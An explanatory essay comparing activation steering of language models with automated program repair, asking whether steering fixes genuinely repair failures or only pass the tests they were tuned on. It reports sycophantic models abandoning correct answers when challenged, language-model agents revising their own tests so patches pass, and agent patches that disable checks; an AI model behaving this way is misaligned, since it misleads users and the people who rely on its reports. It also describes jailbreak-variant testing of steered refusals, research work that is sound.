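# Does activation steering repair language models or only pass the tests it was tuned on?

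## Steering vectors, code patches and what counts as a repair

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its trained weights. An engineer adds a fixed list of numbers to the intermediate results the model computes to produce each word. Computing this list can take under five minutes on one graphics processor, and removing it restores the original model. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse dangerous requests or flatter users less, and they often present it as a fix for one particular failure.

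Automated program repair, an older field with a similar aim, uses tools that search for a code change that makes a buggy program's tests pass. A patch can pass all those tests and still be wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports that the share of such patches ranged from 92% to 98% for three early tools. Steering works in much the same way, in that someone collects examples of a failure, tunes an intervention on them and shows that the failure has gone. Asking whether steering fixes go wrong as patches do requires a definition of repair that applies to both programs and language models.

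### Making a steering vector and using it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each token's list has 4,096 numbers at every layer. Each layer uses a token's list and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, then adds the update to the token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A token's list at a particular layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

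An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond to properties a person would recognise. The beginners' tutorial *Implementing activation steering* gives the simplest method for finding such a direction, which is to subtract the model's activation for the word "Hate" from its activation for the word "Love". Adding the difference while the model processes "I hate the world" should move its internal representation towards that of "I love the world".

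Two words differ in many ways besides the one of interest, so a vector from a single pair carries a lot of noise. The usual remedy is to average over a contrast set, meaning many paired examples with and without the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions with two options. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending in the other letter. The copies differ by a single token, so most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. Write $h^+$ for the activations at the answer letter in the copies that show the behaviour and $h^-$ for those in the copies that don't, all at one layer. The steering vector is

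$$v = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

and the model then runs with every activation $h$ at that layer, from the end of the prompt onwards, replaced by

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour. To see the arithmetic, pretend that activations have only two numbers. If the mean with the behaviour is (4, 1) and the mean without it is (1, 2), then $v$ is (3, −1), and steering at strength 0.5 moves an activation of (2, 2) to (3.5, 1.5).

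The formulas don't specify the layer or the strength, so researchers have to choose them by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of −1 and 1, and found the largest effects at layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 Chat model. Larger strengths degraded the text. They ran this sweep on 50 questions kept out of the contrast set, then used the same 50 to measure how well steering worked. Those questions don't quite qualify as held-out tests in this comparison, because held-out tests must play no part in building, tuning or selecting a fix. The team also tested the vectors on open-ended questions. Adding or subtracting a vector doesn't guarantee the intended effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56,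 but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

Some uses of steering closely resemble bug fixing, because the failure and the right answer are both known and the intervention restores that answer. *Steering*, a set of class notes by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), describes an experiment by Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha on models that fill in type annotations, the labels that specify whether a variable holds text, a number or something else. Lucchetti and Guha started with code where the model predicted the right type. They then edited the code until the prediction went wrong, renaming variables and making other changes that didn't affect the program's meaning. They used the code before and after the edits as the contrast set for a steering vector, which pushed the model back towards the right type.

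Plain steering pushes on every input, whether or not the input needs it. With a small Qwen chat model, a vector meant to produce refusals of harmful requests also produced a refusal to name two countries that use the euro, as Lee, Padhi and colleagues show in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their answer is conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a detector reading the activations says the input calls for it. The detector is a second vector $c$, computed from a contrast set of prompts that do and do not belong to the class of interest, such as harmful and harmless requests. The steered activation becomes

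$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The test therefore measures how closely the activation lines up with $c$. A search over settings picks the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and whether the similarity must fall above or below $\theta$. Once the condition is met, the push stays on for the rest of the reply. The detector works like an if-statement around the fix. This can limit the damage, but the engineer has fitted the condition to examples too, so it can fire on the wrong inputs or miss the right ones.

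### Patches that pass their tests

A program repair tool needs a buggy program and a test suite. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected value. A test's oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right, which here is the expected value. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard arrangement, in which some tests pass and specify the behavior the program must keep, and at least one fails and specifies the bug. The tool locates suspicious lines, generates candidate changes to them, and runs the whole suite on each candidate.

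Take a function, invented for illustration, that should return the middle one of three numbers:

```
def median(a, b, c):
    if a <= b <= c or c <= b <= a:
        return b
    if b <= a <= c or c <= a <= b:
        return a
    return b        # the bug: this should be c
```

The programmer has written three tests, with inputs (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The expected answer is 2 each time. The function passes the first two tests but returns 3 on the third. Suppose the tool proposes three candidates. The first hard-codes the tested answer by changing the last line to `return 2`. The second changes the last line to `return c` but also deletes `or c <= a <= b` from the second condition. The third only changes the last line to `return c`.

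| Input | Right answer | Buggy program | `return 2` | `return c`, condition cut | `return c` only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (test) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 (test) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 (test) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 9, 7 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5, 8, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

All three candidates are plausible patches because they pass every test in the suite. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) calls a plausible patch correct if it is also semantically equivalent to the fix the developer intended, and overfitting if it is not. By this definition, the last candidate is correct and the other two are overfitting.

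The other two patches are wrong in different ways. Yu and colleagues distinguish them by dividing a program's possible inputs into $I_{bug}$, where the original program misbehaves, and $I_{correct}$, where it works. For the median function, $I_{bug}$ contains every input whose third number lies strictly between the other two. The hard-coded patch is an incomplete fix because it corrects only the inputs in $I_{bug}$ whose median is 2. The patch with the shortened condition corrects all of $I_{bug}$ but causes a regression, because it breaks inputs such as (5, 8, 1) that the buggy program got right. Replacing the function's entire body with `return 2` would have both faults and still pass all three tests. A repair has to correct all of $I_{bug}$ and break nothing in $I_{correct}$.

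Anyone can work out the right answer for a median, but experts sometimes disagree about patches to real software. In an example from Ye and colleagues, three repair tools, Arja, DeepRepair and JGenProg, produced the same patch for one bug in a public collection of Java bugs. The Arja team judged the patch correct, the DeepRepair team judged it overfitting, and the JGenProg team could not tell. A panel of outside annotators also judged it overfitting. After an exchange of emails, the DeepRepair and JGenProg teams agreed that the patch was correct. All of them had a human-written patch to compare against, but a steered language model comes with no such reference.

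### A steering fix for disputed answers

Some models abandon a right answer when the user disputes it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for this by replying to the model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later models still switched from a right judgement to a wrong one at rates between 13% and 27.5% after a user asserted something false.

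Suppose an engineer tries to fix this with a steering vector. She finds 50 four-option questions that the model answers correctly and then gets wrong after that one challenge. For each, she writes two endings to the conversation, one that repeats the right letter and one that switches to a wrong letter. She subtracts the mean activation of the switching endings from the mean of the repeating ones, then tries layers and strengths until the model still gives all 50 right answers after the challenge. Her vector is now equivalent to a plausible patch, because it passes every test used to tune it but nobody yet knows whether it works on anything else.

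To say more, she needs counterparts for $I_{bug}$ and $I_{correct}$. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", where the model drops a right answer although the user has offered no new information, from "rational updating", where it drops a wrong answer because the user has supplied evidence. Using this distinction, she can define $I_{bug}$ as every conversation in which the unsteered model would yield without support. The 50 prompts are a tiny sample of these conversations. $I_{correct}$ is everything the unsteered model handles well, and rational updating is the part of it most obviously at risk.

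A repaired model would keep its right answers however the user phrased an empty objection, in any subject and after any number of repetitions, but would still give up a wrong answer when shown a reference that contradicts it. A model with an incomplete fix would keep a right answer after "Are you sure?" but drop it after "I think the answer is C". Challenges can also differ in smaller ways. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares ones that vary in whether they name an answer, end in exclamation marks or include a demand for a concise reply. If the model now defended its wrong answers as well, that would be a regression. The 50 prompts could not reveal it because they all start from a right answer, so a model that keeps whatever it said before would do as well on them as one that keeps only right answers.

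This regression is not hypothetical. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, made almost exactly this vector, from the difference between the mean activations of right answers that models held and right answers that they gave up. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adding it at layer 18 cut the share of right answers abandoned after a challenge from 6.1% to zero. But the unsteered model had also used the same challenge to correct 13.8% of its wrong answers, and with steering that fell to 1.5%. Overall accuracy did not change, and Lee's formula for the effect of a challenge shows how that can happen. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of those that the model abandons and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then accuracy changes by

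$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

The same model got about 66% of first answers right in Lee's main runs. At that rate, challenging the unsteered model corrects about 4.7 answers per 100 questions and makes about 4.0 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.7. Challenging the steered model corrects about 0.5 and makes none wrong. Steering would therefore get a perfect result on a test of caving alone but show almost no effect on a test of accuracy alone.

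To save computing time, Lee read these answers without letting the model reason first. When allowed a full reply, the unsteered model corrects 43% of its wrong answers after a challenge. No one has tested this vector under those conditions, so the regression there could be larger or smaller. As a possible remedy, Lee also tried conditional steering, which pushes the model to hold its answer only when that answer is right. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points when the steering used the true correctness of each first answer, but by at most 0.4 points when detectors had to estimate it, even though those detectors would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one about 81% of the time.

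Regressions can also occur outside disputes. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy made a Llama model less likely to agree with users who said the Earth is round.

### Three meanings of "the failure is still there"

The claim that steering left the underlying failure intact could mean three different things, and it can be true of a fix in one sense but not the others.

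In the plainest sense, a fix only passes its tests if the failure recurs on inputs nobody tested. Evidence of such an incomplete fix comes from held-out tests, especially those close to the failure it was meant to cure. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built such tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. For each jailbreak that had worked on a given model, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts that share the original's structure or its alarming words. If a steered model refuses the original but answers its paraphrases, the fix is incomplete. If it also refuses the harmless prompts, the fix has caused a regression. Passing these tests doesn't fully establish that a fix works, since there is always another paraphrase to try.

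Steering may also replace one error with another. If the right option is A and the unsteered model agrees with a user who insists on B, steering might move the answer to A, but it might equally move it to D. This can't happen when there are only two options. Suppose a model adopts the user's wrong answer on 100 four-option questions, and steering stops it from doing so on 60 of them. If 40 of those answers become right and 20 move to another wrong option, agreement with the user falls by 60 but the number of right answers rises by only 40. An average score doesn't show this, so each decision has to be recorded before and after steering. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) does this for models that must choose between calling a software tool, asking the user for clarification, answering directly and declining. It sorts each targeted error by whether it stays the same, changes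 to the right action or changes to another wrong one. It also records whether decisions that were already right, and that the intervention touches, stay right.

The remaining possibility is that the internal cause keeps operating while the output looks right. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of a failure closely related to the disputed-answer one. In their version, the user states a wrong opinion along with the question. They applied the model's final conversion step to the activations at each layer, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's wrong answer began to score higher than the correct one at around layer 19 of 32. A steering vector added at layer 25 could restore the correct answer while leaving everything up to layer 24 unchanged. Behavioural tests cannot detect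 this, however many are run. Detecting it requires measurements inside the model and experiments that copy activations from one run into another to see which ones change the answer.

A fix can count as a repair even if the internal cause of the failure still operates. Code researchers define repair by inputs and outputs, so a median function that computes the wrong number and then overwrites it with the right one on every input is correct. Steering never alters the weights, so removing the vector brings the failure back in any case. The cause still matters because it gives some idea of where the fix will break. The steering vector has the same strength on every prompt, while the model's tendency to adopt the user's answer presumably varies. If that tendency remains, a user who presses harder than those in the 50 prompts may well overcome the steering, which a held-out test can check.

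## What happened when code patches met tests they had not seen

The most direct check for overfitting uses two independent sets of tests for the same program. A repair tool works with one set, and researchers then run the patched program on the other. Few programs have two thorough sets, but Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, assembled them for homework from a beginners' programming course at the University of California, Davis. They collected 998 buggy student versions of six small C programs, including one that finds the median of three numbers and one that counts syllables. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long.

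### Student programs with two sets of tests

The instructor wrote one set of tests for each program from the assignment's description. Smith and colleagues generated a second set with KLEE, a tool that searches for inputs that together cover every branch of a reference solution. Each set contains six to ten tests. In the main experiment, the repair tools used the instructor's tests, and Smith and colleagues held out the KLEE tests.

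The tools were GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. GenProg starts from a population of randomly altered copies of the program, favours the copies that pass more tests, combines and alters them further, and stops when one copy passes everything or time runs out. It only deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program. TrpAutoRepair makes the same kinds of edit but tries single random changes one after another. Over many runs, GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, and TrpAutoRepair found one for 57%.

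All of these patches passed every test used to make them, but the median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests.

Smith and colleagues then gave the tools only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. The fewer tests a tool had, the worse its patches did on the held-out tests, although the number of tests explained less than half of the variation between patches.

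A patch that passes 75% of held-out tests is an improvement only if the buggy program passed fewer, and often the patch was not an improvement. When a program had started out passing most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair's patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. GenProg showed a slight trend in the other direction. It broke more tests than it fixed in programs that had passed under 75% of their tests, and fixed about as many as it broke in programs that had passed more. TrpAutoRepair's result is more worrying for steering, because a language model that someone wants to steer usually handles most inputs well already.

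The source of the tests had the largest effect. When the two sets swapped roles and the tools worked with KLEE's tests, the patches did far worse on the held-out set. One student's median program shows how this happens. It gave no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Only one of KLEE's six tests, with the input (2, 0, 1), triggered the bug, and it was also the only one in which the second number was smaller than the first. GenProg's patch returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first.

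| Input | Right answer | Student's program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (KLEE's test) | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patch passes all six of KLEE's tests but fails two of the instructor's seven, whereas the student's version failed only one. With a different random seed, GenProg added a line that returns the third number when no other rule applies, and that patch is right for every input. The student's equality checks are correct because when two of the three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median, though Smith and colleagues count the checks as a remaining error. Both patches pass the same six tests, so GenProg could not use those tests to distinguish the correct patch from the faulty one.

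The students had also fixed their own programs, so their fixes could be compared with the tools'. While they worked, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions also failed some of KLEE's tests, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant. Although first-year students are a weak standard of comparison, the result suggests that working towards a test score can lead both people and random search to overfit.

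Smith and colleagues tried two remedies. Reducing each GenProg patch to its essential edits made no difference. Running several patches for the same bug and taking the most common output helped only slightly, and only when the individual patches were poor.

### GenProg's 55 reported fixes

Homework is a long way from software that people depend on. GenProg's reputation rested on a set of 105 bugs in large C programs, 55 of which it had reportedly fixed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back to those patches, and to the ones reported for two related tools, AE and RSRepair. (RSRepair is TrpAutoRepair under another name.)

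For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches produced the right output even on the inputs in its own test suite. The patches passed because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. Some scripts checked only the program's exit code, a number it returns when it stops, and accepted the patch if the code was 0, which conventionally means no error. A program can print nonsense, or nothing, and still exit with 0. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy for checking the output, because a wrong output can pass it. Someone testing a steered model runs the same risk by counting every reply that contains "I cannot" as a refusal, whatever the rest of the reply says.

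That left 18 bugs for which GenProg had a plausible patch. Qi and colleagues found a correct patch for two of them. They produced a test that exposes the fault in each incorrect patch. Many of these tests were already in the original suites, but the weak proxies there had accepted wrong outputs.

| Tool | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
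| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues built Kali, the tool in the bottom row, after reading the patches. GenProg had produced 110 plausible patches for its 18 bugs, and 104 of them amounted to deleting functionality, as did 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Even when the edit looked complicated, it had the same effect as removing one line or block of code, or inserting one statement that leaves the function or program early. If a test fails because some piece of code misbehaves, removing that code often stops the failure, and the other tests still pass as long as few of them depend on what it did. But some patches removed features that users would want, and others opened security holes by removing checks that had kept data within bounds.

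Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting a line or block, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or inserting an early return. It found plausible patches for at least as many bugs as any of the other tools, and correct patches for as many as the best of them. So GenProg, which uses evolutionary search, fixed no more bugs than Kali did.

People had looked at some of these patches and missed the problem. An earlier study tested developers with questions about maintaining patched code and concluded that they could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches delete something.

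Ook Lee's steering vector had an effect similar to deletion in a code patch. It stopped a model from caving but removed most of its ability to correct wrong answers.

Stronger tests blocked GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on all the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It found no patches. They give two possible explanations. The first is that correct patches for most of these bugs may lie outside the set of edits GenProg can make. Another project's tool could in principle reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could reach only three of those. The second is that the search had little to guide it, because most of the bugs come with a single failing test, and a candidate either passes that test or looks no better than the original program. Tools that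 drew on other information did better. Prophet, which ranks candidate patches by their resemblance to successful human ones, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs.

### Repair by symbolic reasoning

GenProg generates candidate patches and checks them against the tests. Another family of tools first works out what the faulty code would have to compute, so one might expect its patches to generalise better. Angelix, a leading tool of this kind in the late 2010s, replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown, runs the program on the tests, and derives the values the unknown must take for every test to pass. It then searches for an expression that yields those values, giving priority to those close to the original code.

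More than one patch can still pass the same tests. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an expression that must equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both y − x and x satisfy this test. If the original code was x − y, the repair tool Angelix might choose y − x because it keeps the minus sign. That is a sensible guess, but the test supports x equally well.

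Le and colleagues reused the student programs that Angelix could handle and counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one held-out test. Of Angelix's 81 patches for these programs, 61 (75%) overfitted, as did 44 of 81 patches (54%) for a separate collection of bugs from programming contests. The rate was 68% to 90% across the two collections for an older tool and two versions of Angelix that find the expression differently.

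More tests made little difference. Angelix overfitted in 72 of 86 patches (84%) with a quarter of the instructor's tests, and in 52 of 66 (79%) with three quarters. It did about as well with KLEE's tests as with the instructor's. Both results differ from what Smith and colleagues found for random search. Le and colleagues suggest that symbolic tools may be safer to use with a poor test suite. But their way of counting may explain part of the difference, because a patch that fails one held-out test counts as overfitting just as one that fails four does, so it would miss that improvement if extra tests produced it.

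### Language models and hidden tests

Most leading repair tools are now language-model agents that read a bug report, find the relevant code, write a change and check it. Developers compare many of these tools on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 widely used Python projects, or on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people screened for quality. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, found that the top score on the Verified subset had reached 76.8% by September 2025.

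Unlike the older collections, SWE-bench gives the agent the code and a written report of the problem, but no test that reveals the bug. It then grades the patch with hidden tests from the developers' own fix, which is a harder standard than GenProg's patches had to meet.

When tests are missing, many agents write their own from the bug report and risk overfitting to them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured this overfitting on 449 problems. A language model wrote a patch and, separately, a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model's own test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed them.

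The model then revised its work wherever its patch had failed the generated test. In each of up to 15 rounds, it saw what had gone wrong and chose whether to change the code or the test. After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed their tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. The overall rate rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Part of this rise probably reflects the problems themselves, since a model only revised its work on problems where its first attempt had failed. Eight of Claude's revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one of those had already passed them before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five.

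Hiding the generated test during revision and telling the model only whether its patch had passed did not reliably help. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the real hidden tests. Even then, 5.8% of Claude's patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's passed those tests but broke something that the project's older tests covered.

Patches can also pass the hidden tests and still be wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all the other tests in each project on 877 passing patches by three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, with little difference between the agents.

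Wang and colleagues also looked for faults that no existing test covers. For each patch, a language model tried to write a test that would give different results on the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, because the bug report may not specify the correct behaviour, so they examined 77 of these cases by hand. They judged 22 patches wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because two thirds of the sample was undecided.

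Half of the 22 wrong patches caused regressions, and six were incomplete fixes. One of the regressions was in a mathematics library that failed to create certain points because a check wrongly identified their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch disabled it in the situation described in the bug report, so the library then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The patch came from a language model rather than a random search, but it is close to what Kali would have done.

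### Stricter tests and their own mistakes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate, using stricter tests generated with language models. These tests reject 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score falls from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it drops to fifth place. In one problem, the patch had to pass a database password to another program as text. The benchmark's test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting it, but they fail if the password is a number.

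Tests this strict may check for behaviour that the bug report didn't require. Shen, Zhang and Wang (November 2026) counted the released SWE-ABS verdicts for a larger set of 39 agents in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* and found a similar rate, 18.6%. They also checked a sample of the verdicts, all from the web framework Django. Of 60 patches that SWE-ABS had marked wrong, they reclassified eight as correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail of the developers' fix, such as the wording of a message. Of 30 marked correct, they reclassified three as wrong. That left 55 wrong patches, and for 32 of them the report may not require the behaviour that the patch gets wrong. A language model made that last judgement, so the count of 32 is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a large part of the 19.8% depends on how one reads the bug reports.

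The benchmark's original tests also reject some working solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI examined the problems that models often fail, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company considered almost 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tests broken.

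### Patches that maintainers would turn away

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five language models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

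The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

Many of the rejections had nothing to do with whether the patch worked. Maintainers gave a main reason for each one: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons bear on whether a patch is a repair, because a poorly written patch can still fix its bug completely. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its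 patches also passed the tests and were then rejected over core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus the acceptance rate barely changed, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

One half is therefore too high an estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong, unless the maintainers missed many faults. They may have missed some, because they had to review without the automatic checks their projects normally run.

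METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the benchmark's tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems. This rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI looked only at problems that models often fail, and faulty tests are one reason models fail them.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

Smith and colleagues and Le and colleagues used the same collection of student programs and both reported a figure of 75%, but for different measures. Smith and colleagues found that a typical patch passes 75% of held-out tests, while Le and colleagues found that 75% of patches fail at least one. Both findings could be true of the same set of patches.

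The percentage of test results that are failures can differ widely from the percentage of patches that are wrong. If ten patches each fail one of ten held-out tests, 10% of the test results are failures, but 100% of the patches are wrong. If one patch fails all ten tests and the other nine pass them all, 10% of the results are still failures, but only 10% of the patches are wrong.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
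|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | held-out tests failed | tests run on the median patch | 25% |
| Qi and colleagues | bugs with no correct patch | 55 bugs GenProg reportedly fixed | 96% |
| Le and colleagues | patches failing any held-out test | 81 Angelix patches to student programs | 75% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | patches failing the hidden tests | 229 Claude patches that passed a generated test | 21.8% |
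| Wang and colleagues | patches failing the project's other tests | 877 patches that passed the hidden tests | 7.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | patches failing stricter tests | 11,041 patches that passed the hidden tests | 19.8% |
| METR | patches maintainers would reject, adjusted | 265 patches that passed the hidden tests | about half |

GenProg's failure rate depends on which bugs are included. Of the 55 bugs it reportedly fixed, 53 (96%) have no correct patch. Excluding the 37 bugs whose patches failed their own tests leaves 18, of which 16 (89%) have no correct patch.

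The newer studies also start with different patches. Ahmed and colleagues start with patches that passed a test the model wrote for itself, and use the hidden tests to decide which are correct. Wang and colleagues start with patches that had already passed the hidden tests. Some patches counted as correct in Ahmed's figures would presumably count as wrong in Wang's, so the 7.8% comes on top of the 21.8%. METR's figure is the only one in the table that includes rejections for poor style.

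Steering results need the same care. The claim that a vector "fails on 20% of new prompts" could mean a fifth of all replies, a fifth of the failures it was meant to fix, or a fifth of the cases that passed the original test.

### Whether stronger tools overfit less

Repair tools have improved greatly. GenProg correctly fixed two of 105 bugs, while the top agent on SWE-bench Verified solves 62.2% of 500 problems even when graded with the stricter SWE-ABS tests. The two sets of problems differ in programming language and difficulty, but those differences are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. The share of passing patches that are wrong has probably fallen too, from around nine in ten for GenProg to between one in ten and one in five, though for the reasons just given, only the direction of that change deserves much trust.

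Comparisons within a single study are safer but less encouraging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overfit less than GPT-4o in Ahmed's experiment. But among the three agents that Wang and colleagues examined, the highest-scoring agent had the largest share of patches that failed the project's other tests, 8.4% against 7.2% for the lowest-scoring, though this difference is only a few patches and may be chance. On the SWE-ABS tests, 83 of the leading agent's 394 passing patches (21%) fail, slightly more than the average for the top 30. METR found that acceptance by maintainers had risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but it regards this as weak evidence, and the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

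One possible reason is that a stronger tool produces plausible patches for harder problems, where a weaker one would have failed. Some of those patches will be wrong, which keeps the rate of wrong patches up even as the tool improves on easier problems. The rise in complaints about core functionality between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet fits this explanation.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting occurs because a test suite only partly describes the right behaviour. A better tool may guess the rest correctly more often, as Prophet did by learning from human patches, but even then its user can't tell from the tests alone which guesses were right. An engineer with 50 tuning prompts would face the same problem, even with a better method of computing steering vectors.

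Wrong patches are also hard to spot by reading them. Shen and colleagues asked three recent Claude models to review the 55 wrong patches in their sample. The models had the bug report and the full code, and could write and run their own tests. The most careful model, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting in the study, accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

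## How to tell whether a set of tests is good enough

When a wrong patch passes, we learn after the fact that the tests were too weak. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to judge beforehand whether a set of tests is good enough, a problem they call test adequacy.

### When passing tests would prove a program right

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart defined two conditions that together would make passing tests proof that a program is correct. Both conditions apply to the rule for choosing tests rather than to any particular set. A rule is reliable for a given program if the program either passes every set of tests the rule allows or fails every one. A rule is valid if, whenever the program is wrong for some input, it fails at least one allowed set.

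If a rule is both reliable and valid, passing any one set of tests it allows proves that the program is correct. If the program were wrong, at least one allowed set would fail because the rule is valid, and then all of them would fail because it is reliable, so none could pass.

If a median function's whole body is `return 2`, the rule "choose inputs whose median is 2" is reliable, because every test set it allows passes, but it isn't valid, because none of those sets can expose the fault. The rule "choose any three inputs" is valid, because some choices expose the fault, but not reliable, because others don't.

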